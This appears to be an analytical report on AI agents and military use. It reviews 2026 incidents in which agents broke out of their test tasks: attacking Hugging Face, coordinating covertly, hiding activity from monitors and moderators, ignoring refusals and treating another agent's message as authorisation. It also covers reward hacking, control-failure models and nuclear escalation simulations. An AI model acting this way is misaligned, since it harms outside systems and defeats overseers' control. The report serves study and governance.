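OpenAI told the same inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. The documented cases are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says that a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident was in April.

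OpenAI's agents also seem to have used a public website as a message board. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, who found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a nearly dormant German programming wiki. The agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

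### Comparing and classifying the cases

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | British test runs | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Exploit practice software | Capture a flag in a practice network | Solve a challenge in a practice network | Research medicine spending |
| Limits | OpenAI: no internet, no contact between agents | Anthropic: prompt said no internet, but the connection was open | AISI: internet allowed, no ban on approaching people | OpenAI allowed web research; the portal refused some requests |
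| Harm found | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Stolen credentials, exposed data, malicious code on 15 systems | None | Non-public files read |
| Break-in or first action to discovery by the developer or tester | 9 days | About three months for the earliest | 3 days | At most 54 days |
| Discovery to public disclosure | 1 day | 6 days | Disclosed by August | At least 43 days |
| Best label | Misalignment | Operator error | Misalignment | Misalignment |
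| Second label | Operator error | Misalignment, where a model continued after recognising a real target | Operator error | None needed |

All four incidents involve agentic risk rather than misuse, because the harm depended on steps that the agents chose. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI asked for hacking only of practice targets, and their employees would be very unlikely to have attacked Hugging Face or invented people to deceive a volunteer programmer if they had chosen every step themselves. In the British case, the risk was mostly of harm that didn't happen.

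Operator error and misalignment overlap in three of the cases because a flawed test can expose a harmful tendency. An open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it kept attacking after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. OpenAI's lack of monitoring explains why the Hugging Face attack lasted for days, but the agents decided to attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards, but the task required web access and the refusals were clear, so misalignment is enough to describe the case.

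The incidents count as loss of control only under the looser definitions. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. The agents had obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by then, but regaining control was still possible and, though expensive, not extremely costly. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past agent activity. A full year at that rate would cost about $183 million, far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues place the start of bounded loss of control.

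### Faulty tests, score-seeking or something worse

Better testing would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic could have checked the connection beforehand. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Fixing cybersecurity tests alone would not have addressed the problem with the Medicare agent, which wasn't taking a hacking test or working in a sealed environment.

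Score-seeking explains more of the agents' conduct. AI researchers call it reward hacking, meaning specification gaming in pursuit of a higher score. OpenAI found that during one of the prototype's training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

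The evidence for this reading comes mainly from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes for itself before acting. In the transcripts METR saw, whenever agents reasoned about falsifying records, they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. This makes the Hugging Face attack look less like a rebellion. However, a chain of thought may not fully show what led to an action. The other cases are also less reassuring, because the agent in the British test hid its actions from a human reviewer and the agents on the German wiki apparently tried to evade human moderators.

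An essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, presents the coordination between OpenAI's agents as the most troubling aspect. Some agents set tripwires to observe the scorer and report back to the others, although this could end their own run. One wrote: "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The essay describes this as "kamikaze logic" that no human operator seems to have specified.

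The same essay warns against reading human motives into the behaviour. It finds no reason to think the agents felt loyalty or feared death, since a system that pursues a good score may hide a shortcut simply because hiding it helps. METR's findings support the warning, and the evidence does not require the devotion that the word "kamikaze" suggests. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had almost no score left to lose, either because little of their budget remained or because they had already seen their flag in a way they expected the scorer to punish. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

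Hugging Face's staff were also reluctant to attribute malice to the agent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Albanese's remark that the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" is a fair description of what happened, but it does not show that the agent was stubborn.

The coordination was harmful even without malice. Agents divided the work, shared discoveries and achieved things that METR doubts even a long-running agent could have done alone. Some refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

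OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control has become possible. That seems right about what could happen. The evidence so far shows that people were late to control the agents because they did not understand what they were seeing, not that the agents were impossible to stop. Later agents might behave the same way but conceal it better. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether developers' remedies address the cause. No independent investigator has yet answered either question about the Hugging Face incident.

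### What follows for military settings

None of these agents worked for an armed force, and most were being tested with safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software of its public product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An estimate of the danger of an ordinary office agent based on the July incidents would therefore probably be too high.

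Military cyber units, however, may want something closer to the test configuration. A filter that blocks attacks on computers is useless to a unit whose job is attacking them, and commanders would value persistence. If such a unit told an agent to get into an adversary's air defence network and no way in existed, the agent might go through a hospital or an ally's network instead. OpenAI's agents left their assigned targets in much the same situation. OpenAI is now training its models to report an impossible task or stop safely. An armed force would need to verify that its agents do this before giving them open-ended orders.

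One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Armed forces have long required officers to authenticate important orders. An agent that accepts another agent's message as permission defeats the purpose of authentication, even if every human in the chain of command follows the rules.

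Mythos 5's mistake about the date raises a different concern, that an agent trained in military simulations might mistake a real operation for another exercise, since armed forces make their simulations as realistic as possible. Telling the agent whether an operation is real would help only if the statement were always true. Anthropic's prompt wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which made the real targets look fictional.

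War would also make such errors harder to notice. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that conflict may lead actors to deploy AI systems hastily and give them more access, and may make failures harder to observe, attribute and stop. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and it depends on the parties having very capable AI. But the 2026 delays make the claim about detection fairly believable. OpenAI had full access to its own logs and no enemy interfering with them, yet it took eight weeks from the first observed warnings to understand what its agents were doing.

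The War on the Rocks essay urges defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command. It also notes that most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack came from voluntary disclosure, with OpenAI controlling access to the data. A defence ministry that buys agents can use its contracts to demand complete logs, prompt notice of incidents and the right to send in its own investigators. It would have less leverage when the agent belongs to someone else. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI for the agent that entered its portal, and learned of the intrusion from an email it could easily have missed.

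## Delegating military tasks: from autonomous weapons to AI agents

Before a defence ministry can write such terms into a contract, it has to decide which tasks to delegate. Armed forces have delegated parts of the use of force to machines for decades, and writers on AI agents often cite older weapons and targeting software as precedents. Those systems took over different tasks and left people different opportunities to intervene.

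### Three kinds of delegation

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets after someone activates it. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes options for a person who formally makes the decision. People can give an AI agent a whole task, such as drawing up a supply plan or finding intruders in a network. Small Wars Journal describes the move from decision support to agents as a shift from providing information to acting within command-and-control workflows.

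| | Autonomous weapon system | Decision-support system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | People choose the area, the time, the target types and the firing mode | People choose the data and the threshold for a recommendation | People set the goal, tools, permissions and limits |
| While it works | A supervisor can abort an attack, given a working link and enough time | A person accepts, rejects or checks each proposal | A person can approve certain steps, pause the agent or withdraw its access |
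| If nobody intervenes | It attacks | Nothing happens | It takes every step that needs no approval |
| Afterwards | People can switch it off before the next attack | People can cancel an order until someone carries it out | People can revoke its credentials and undo whatever is reversible |

The third row matters most. Decision-support software can't act without an operator, so even a tired or distracted one is a safeguard of sorts. With an agent, the effect of inattention depends on which steps its builders chose to make subject to approval.

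One system can belong to more than one column. Rickli and Knappe report that Ukrainian manufacturers are working on drones with built-in language models, so that an operator could tell a drone by voice to enter a building. Such a drone would be an agent, and it would also be an autonomous weapon if it chose whom to attack inside. They say that most AI in weapons currently follows fixed rules, and that nobody has documented a fully autonomous weapon system with all the relevant features.

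### Patriot, Kargu-2 and Lavender

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies aircraft and missiles by how they fly and what signals they send. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the software, using criteria that were too broad, had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

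Less public information is available about the second shooting. *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a false missile track and a battery in automatic firing mode. When an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, they fired. If that is right, the Patriot worked as decision support on 23 March, when people acted on its classification, and as an autonomous weapon ten days later, because it was set to fire automatically. Having a person at the controls did not prevent the deaths in either case, and in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

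In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones and other weapons had hunted down retreating forces there in 2020. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among these weapons and wrote that they were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets reported this as the first time a drone had killed people autonomously. The panel did not claim that. It identified no one whom a Kargu-2 had killed, and did not show that any particular strike took place in autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. The wreckage would probably look the same whether or not an operator had ordered the strike, so outside investigators may never be able to tell.

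In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender, an Israeli targeting tool, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, saying that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts examine each target independently. It is therefore well established that the tool exists, but the review times and error rate come from anonymous testimony that the military rejects.

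None of these three systems was an AI agent. The Patriot followed rules its designers had written, the Kargu-2 at most recognised and attacked a target, and Lavender, even on Abraham's account, rated people without planning what to do about them. The three cases are good evidence of how people behave around military automation, but not of what happens when software chooses its own steps.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

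A story from 2023 seems to fill this gap. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence sites. The drone lost points when its operator forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

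No such simulation took place. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run such a test. Rickli and Knappe report the correction, but add that such scenarios may become more probable as agents grow more autonomous. The story clearly illustrates specification gaming, because a drone scored only on destroyed targets can score higher by removing whatever stops it from firing. But it is not evidence of how often a real system would do this. The 2026 incidents, which involved no weapons, are much better evidence for that concern.

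### The case for agentic warfare

Scale AI, an American company that sells data and AI systems to the Pentagon, did much to popularize the phrase "agentic warfare." In March 2025, it won a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a project to give military planners AI agents, starting with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) covers a later contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of a deal from September 2025. Scale AI therefore has a commercial interest in arguing that armed forces need agents.

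Two of its employees, Tadross and Jonker (2026), set out the argument in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*. American forces have excellent sensors and weapons, but staff officers connect them by hand, through a planning process that Tadross and Jonker trace back to Napoleon. A full operational plan can take two years to write. They want some agents to watch for threats, for instance by directing a better sensor at whatever a cheap one has detected, and others to test plans overnight in thousands of simulations. Commanders would move from being "in the loop", where they review each piece of data, to "on the loop", where they set the intent and supervise. Tadross and Jonker argue that an enemy would have less reason to attack if it knew that American commanders could always decide faster.

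Scale AI compares faster planning to a chess game in which one side makes three moves for each move of the other. But chess players can see the whole board, and their moves take effect immediately. A headquarters that plans three times as fast still has the same number of trucks, and it may be working from bad information. The deterrence argument is also weak because good planning software is much harder to demonstrate to an adversary than a submarine. An adversary that does believe in the software may decide to strike before the faster side can act.

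Other proponents have less commercial interest in the technology. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS report funded by the Pentagon's AI office, Jensen finds that smaller staffs generate better options faster than large traditional ones. He also wants people to verify the recommendations and take over if networks fail. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that agents could reduce groupthink and favour-seeking among planners. That is possible, since agents have no careers to protect, but if every headquarters uses the same model, they will all share its blind spots.

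The case for delegating military tasks is strongest for routine work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined decision support for ammunition resupply and for planning daily air missions, which follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline. It concluded that software could make both faster with fewer people while keeping human judgement, but these gains do not require an agent that acts on its own.

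*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, objects that proponents treat agentic warfare as inevitable when governments are free to choose whether to adopt it. It also asks whether operators have meaningful control when they approve targeting decisions whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### What armed forces have deployed

Nearly all the public evidence on military agents is American. China's armed forces are exploring teams of agents, but Rickli and Knappe could not establish how far Russia, Ukraine or Israel have progressed. They consider improved planning and decision support plausible within one to three years, but autonomous swarms and fully agentic weapons speculative.

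The largest documented deployment is for clerical work. In early 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon's name since September 2025) gave staff a Google tool for building their own agents. According to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the tool is available to all three million personnel for tasks such as writing after-action reports and memos. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff built more than 103,000 agents within five weeks and used them 1.1 million times, an average of about 11 uses per agent. Many of these agents probably have little agency, since drafting a report from a template takes few independent steps. Users are supposed to review the drafts. Fortune (2026) found that less than half of the department's employees were using AI in June, and that the quality of the resulting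 work was unproven.

Agent Network is closer to combat. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced in June 2026 a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department stresses that the agents don't select or strike targets autonomously. Its AI strategy from January had described the project more ambitiously, as covering everything from campaign planning to executing the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The department also promises testing throughout development and fielding, so the announcement does not establish that any command has relied on the agents in an operation.

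Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only so much computation for each word fragment it processes, so some tasks are too complex for it to get right. This limit applies to a model working alone, but an agent can pass a calculation to an ordinary program. A defence intelligence security official outside the project raised a more practical worry, telling Defense One that governing all the department's agents will be nearly impossible.

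The clearest case of agents acting on live military systems is in cyber defence. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a task force of about a dozen people to build agents for jobs such as network analysis. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a DefenseScoop article, the agents train in an isolated environment and then work in the Army's part of the Pentagon network, where human operators check and retrain them. The head of the command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had "strayed" so far and that the command would loosen the guardrails in steps. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him saying that all work still has a human in the loop. The command has published no results that would let outsiders check his statements.

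The same command also wants an offensive agent. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept into documents for contractors. The documents call for a tool that finds its way through an adversary's network with "minimal human oversight" and reports back as little as possible. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists. If the Army builds it as described, people could intervene mainly before launch, by choosing where and what the agent may attack. In this it would be more like a drone without a data link than the supervised agents on the Army's own network. Experts told The Intercept that the agent might pass through civilian systems, such as a water utility's, on the way to its target.

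In the war against Iran, the American military reportedly used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which includes Anthropic's Claude. Rickli and Knappe cite reports that the model proposed hundreds of targets in order of priority and that American forces struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. By this account, Maven was decision support, because people still ordered the strikes.

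### Automation bias and meaningful human control

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken much longer. Ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes per target, and planners may have studied many of the targets for years. The average also doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations and to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more events than those without one. They also followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be correct.

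The effect does not change steadily with experience. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task of identifying aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, people who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public working at a screen, so the result may not apply to trained officers in combat. It does suggest that a short familiarisation course could do harm by making people over-rely on the algorithm.

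Organisations can also make deferring to software the safe choice for commanders. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard, who is enthusiastic about planning agents, imagines a commander who ignores the software's advice and loses a battle. If the army punishes that commander, others will learn to follow the advice blindly. They might do so to protect their careers, even if they have no bias towards trusting the software.

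Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and authority to direct a use of force and answer for it. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and diplomats still disagree about what it requires. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly with two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who direct it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons changed. Second, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

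A well-understood mine-clearing robot might meet these conditions while working alone. Human approval isn't enough to meet them if, for example, a tired officer approves a target every 20 seconds.

### Does approving a plan count as control?

Suppose a commander asks an AI agent how to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river. The agent returns three plans, all of which destroy the same bridge. She reads them carefully and picks the one with the fewest expected casualties. She has decided only how to destroy the bridge, because the agent gave her no option that left it standing. If her own officers would have suggested mining the approaches instead, the loss of the bridge is a result of the agent's choice of plans.

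Commanders have always chosen among options that others prepared, so picking from a list does not by itself rule out control. But a commander can ask the officer who wrote a plan what he left out. Officers from different branches will have argued about the plan beforehand, and all of them can face a court martial. An AI agent can also produce an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not reflect what actually led to the plan.

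Approval therefore counts as control only if the commander knows which options the agent discarded and why, can check the main facts without the agent, and can reject every option without penalty. She also needs time to do these things, and a headquarters that adopts agents to decide faster will be tempted to cut that time.

Even a careful approval covers only the plan an officer has read, and an agent that also carries out the plan will revise it. Suppose she approves a route for a fuel convoy, and twenty minutes later the agent finds the road blocked and sends the trucks through a town. The agent could ask her to approve each change, but that would lose much of the speed. If it doesn't ask, she has in effect approved a range of possible plans, most of which nobody had written yet. Her approval then means something only if she sets limits on that range, for example by ruling out populated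 areas. Tadross and Jonker's commander "on the loop", who sets strategic intent, would be in control only if the intent included such limits and the agent reliably kept to them.

### The control deficit and the six governance failures

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman et al., 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, uses the term "control deficit" for the gap between what agents can do and what people can responsibly manage. The paper finds this deficit in four areas: technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust, missing rules, and the ease with which adversaries can use the same technology. Its main claim is that these problems reinforce one another. Operators distrust agents that are unreliable and easy to manipulate, so organisations delay using them. Without experience of agents in use, officials write rules that are too strict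 or too loose. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt agents, which leaves less time to fix the original weaknesses.

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) examines what can go wrong between one operator and the agents under their command. Sahoo names six failures and considers all but two, irreversible commitment and state divergence, to be without precedent in older automation.

| Failure | What happens | Evidence so far |
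|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it, perhaps because an enemy planted false information | Good outside the military. Tests repeatedly show that hidden text can redirect agents |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction but hardly changes what it does | Indirect. Models have evaded oversight in laboratories |
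| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's | Indirect. Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real, but no operator was correcting it |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Partial. Agents have wiped data and services, but usually in one step |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Good. OpenAI took eight weeks to understand its agents' activity |
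| Cascade severance | Agents treat one another as threats until the group no longer responds to people | None from real operations |

The second Patriot shooting is an older example of state divergence, if the officer did not realise that ready launchers would fire. Army research also provides some support for interpretive divergence. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planning system that soldiers have tried. Its researchers consider communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle, and they let leaders draw on a shared map to reduce misunderstandings.

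Sahoo's remedy is a "Control Quality Score" that tells a commander from minute to minute how much control is left. It takes six measurements, one for each failure, scales each from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

If the score falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they stop acting autonomously. In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander tells them to ignore the supposed target, but one drone makes only 40% of the change ordered. The six measurements are then 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The score is the lowest of these, 0.58, so the drones may take only reversible actions. An average would have been 0.78, which is above the 0.6 threshold.

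The scenario also exposes a flaw, because if disobedience had been the only problem, the drones would have kept their freedom of action even though one of them was ignoring most of an order. Sahoo divides the 40% by a target of 60%, so the disobedience scores 0.67, above the 0.6 threshold for restrictions. The 0.58 comes from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's. The limit on irreversible actions is also loose. Each action uses up between 0 and 1 of a drone's budget of 5, and the share left is one of the six measurements. If the other five stayed high, a drone could take three completely irreversible actions before the restrictions stopped it, because only the third would bring the score below 0.6, to 0.4. Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements need calibration against real data, that watching them could overload operators, and that an enemy could deliberately lower the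 score to paralyse the agents.

Dotterrer and colleagues have more evidence for the technical part of their argument. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences against attacks such as prompt injection, with success rates above 90%. They add that training environments for defensive agents often assume complete knowledge of the network, which real defenders never have. Some of their other evidence is already out of date. They argue that agents lack the persistence for long attacks, partly because an older OpenAI model scored zero on a test of multi-stage operations, but OpenAI's agents kept up the attack on Hugging Face for days. They also describe GTG-1002 as the first documented autonomous cyberattack, although according to Anthropic's report, people approved the main steps.

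The cycle is a hypothesis that came out of three months of weekly discussions among the researchers, who call their analysis interpretive. One of its links already looks doubtful, at least in the United States, where distrust has done little to delay adoption. Pentagon staff built 103,000 agents in five weeks, and the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, told the October conference that fears should not stop the service from fully embracing the technology. Deployment is moving faster than the rules, so if someone records the results, officials will soon have the experience that Dotterrer and colleagues say they lack.

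Army Cyber Command could already strengthen Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed by reporting how often operators rejected an agent's work and how many errors were found only later. A low rejection rate could mean that the agents are good or that operators have stopped checking their work. Sahoo proposes sending agents small test corrections, disguised as routine orders, to see whether they still obey. Planting known errors in the agents' output would similarly test whether operators are still checking it.

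## Escalation: what simulated crises show

An error that operators miss does the most damage in a crisis, because another government may react to it before anyone corrects it. Nobody has documented a crisis between states that an AI agent started or made worse. The debate therefore relies on older near misses and on simulations in which language models play national leaders.

### How an agent could worsen a crisis

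Suppose one of two hostile states uses an AI agent to watch a disputed border. The rival holds an exercise there every autumn, and this year it brings field hospitals closer to the border than usual. The agent therefore reports that an attack is likely, although the rival is only practising medical evacuation.

The agent then recommends putting bombers on alert. This makes tactical sense because bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy, but it ignores how the other side will see the alert. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that such software may keep recommending escalation because it optimises for tactical results and neglects political ones.

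The warning and a finished plan arrive within a minute, and the commander feels pressed to answer just as quickly. The bombers are on alert before any diplomat has asked about the hospitals. Without the agent, the staff might have asked whether the exercise was routine, but now they are debating how many bombers to alert. Automation bias and flattery both make it harder to go back to whether the exercise was routine. IAPS notes that these systems may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down the expected collateral damage.

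An alert the commander approved in this way would be inadvertent escalation, and one the agent ordered itself would be closer to accidental escalation.

Speed is not necessarily harmful, since an agent that takes a minute to compare an exercise with the previous ten could give the commander more time to think. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, because states respond to the target, the damage and the casualties. But it predicts that AI's speed and opacity will leave more room for misperception.

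According to the Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which cites the Department of War, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged it as carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had apparently used an ordinary chatbot. This account is second-hand and from a partisan outlet, so its details may be unreliable. If it is accurate, the chatbot supplied a false claim and people chose every later step, so the case falls outside agentic risk. It does fit the argument of *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), an academic article, that existing AI systems are beginning to influence how states decide whether to fight.

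### The 1983 false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received data from the early-warning satellites. Relations were tense, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

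In later interviews, Petrov said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected missiles that early. He was never certain, and put the odds of a real attack at about even.

Petrov judged whether the satellite reading made sense using his knowledge of American strategy and of the satellite system's weaknesses, neither of which was in the data. A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy and would probably point out that five missiles make an odd first strike, but it is less clear that it would act on that observation.

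One case cannot show that people are generally better at this. Petrov thought that other officers might have reported the alarm as real. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have stopped the process later. In a real attack, the same doubt would have used up several of the few minutes the Soviet leadership had.

### Eight nations run by one model

The current debate about language models and escalation largely goes back to an experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which used models from 2023. Eight invented nations, named after colours and loosely modelled on real ones, interacted for 14 simulated days. In each run, a single model made the decisions for all eight. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.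 Each agent could take up to three actions a day and send unlimited messages.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 runs, with no human players. To measure escalation, they scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation through 12 for non-violent escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, then averaged the daily totals across the nations.

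All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline afterwards. Average escalation scores ended higher than they began in every condition, though most of these rises were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest rise, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. The paper reports this as a 256% increase, but the correct figure is 156%.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 used them about once per run, or in 0.21% of its actions, and GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions. GPT-4-Base is a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, and it gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one attack.

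The average escalation score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and a government that chose the model with the lower average could pick the more dangerous one. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without any violent acts, because many small provocations add up. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.44, although it sometimes attacked other nations and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

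### The King's College nuclear games

Two years later, Payne (2026) tested newer models at King's College London in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Again, there were no human players.

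Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centres. The list adapts the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical values. Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention, which it did not have to follow.

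Press coverage has made the results less clear. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* does not consistently distinguish threats from strikes, and it gives GPT-5.2's rate of tactical nuclear use as 79%, while Payne reports 64%. Nuclear signalling means alerts, demonstrations and threats, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". It occurred in every game, and both sides did it in 95% of games. The separate figure for tactical nuclear use is also 95%.

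| Highest level reached | All 21 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | Three instances | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Even the figure for tactical use may be somewhat too high. The threshold is a value on the ladder, and two of the options above it are threats against cities, not attacks, so a game could count as nuclear use even if no weapon was used. Payne mentions three times when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. If all three came from separate games in which no weapon was ever used, the share would fall from 20 in 21 games to 17 in 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

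Only one of the three full nuclear wars was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step (once a final warning, once a campaign of tactical strikes), and the game's accident rule turned it into all-out war. The rule gave any move at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, which is about what the rule alone would produce, since 20 nuclear-level moves with a 10% risk each give an 88% chance of at least one.

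The accidents also put the models in something like Petrov's position, because the other side saw an aggressive move and could not know it was unintended. Some models treated their own accidents as useful bluffs. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but then predicted only a threat on the turn that ended in nuclear war. Unlike Gemini, Petrov acted on his suspicion that the obvious reading was wrong.

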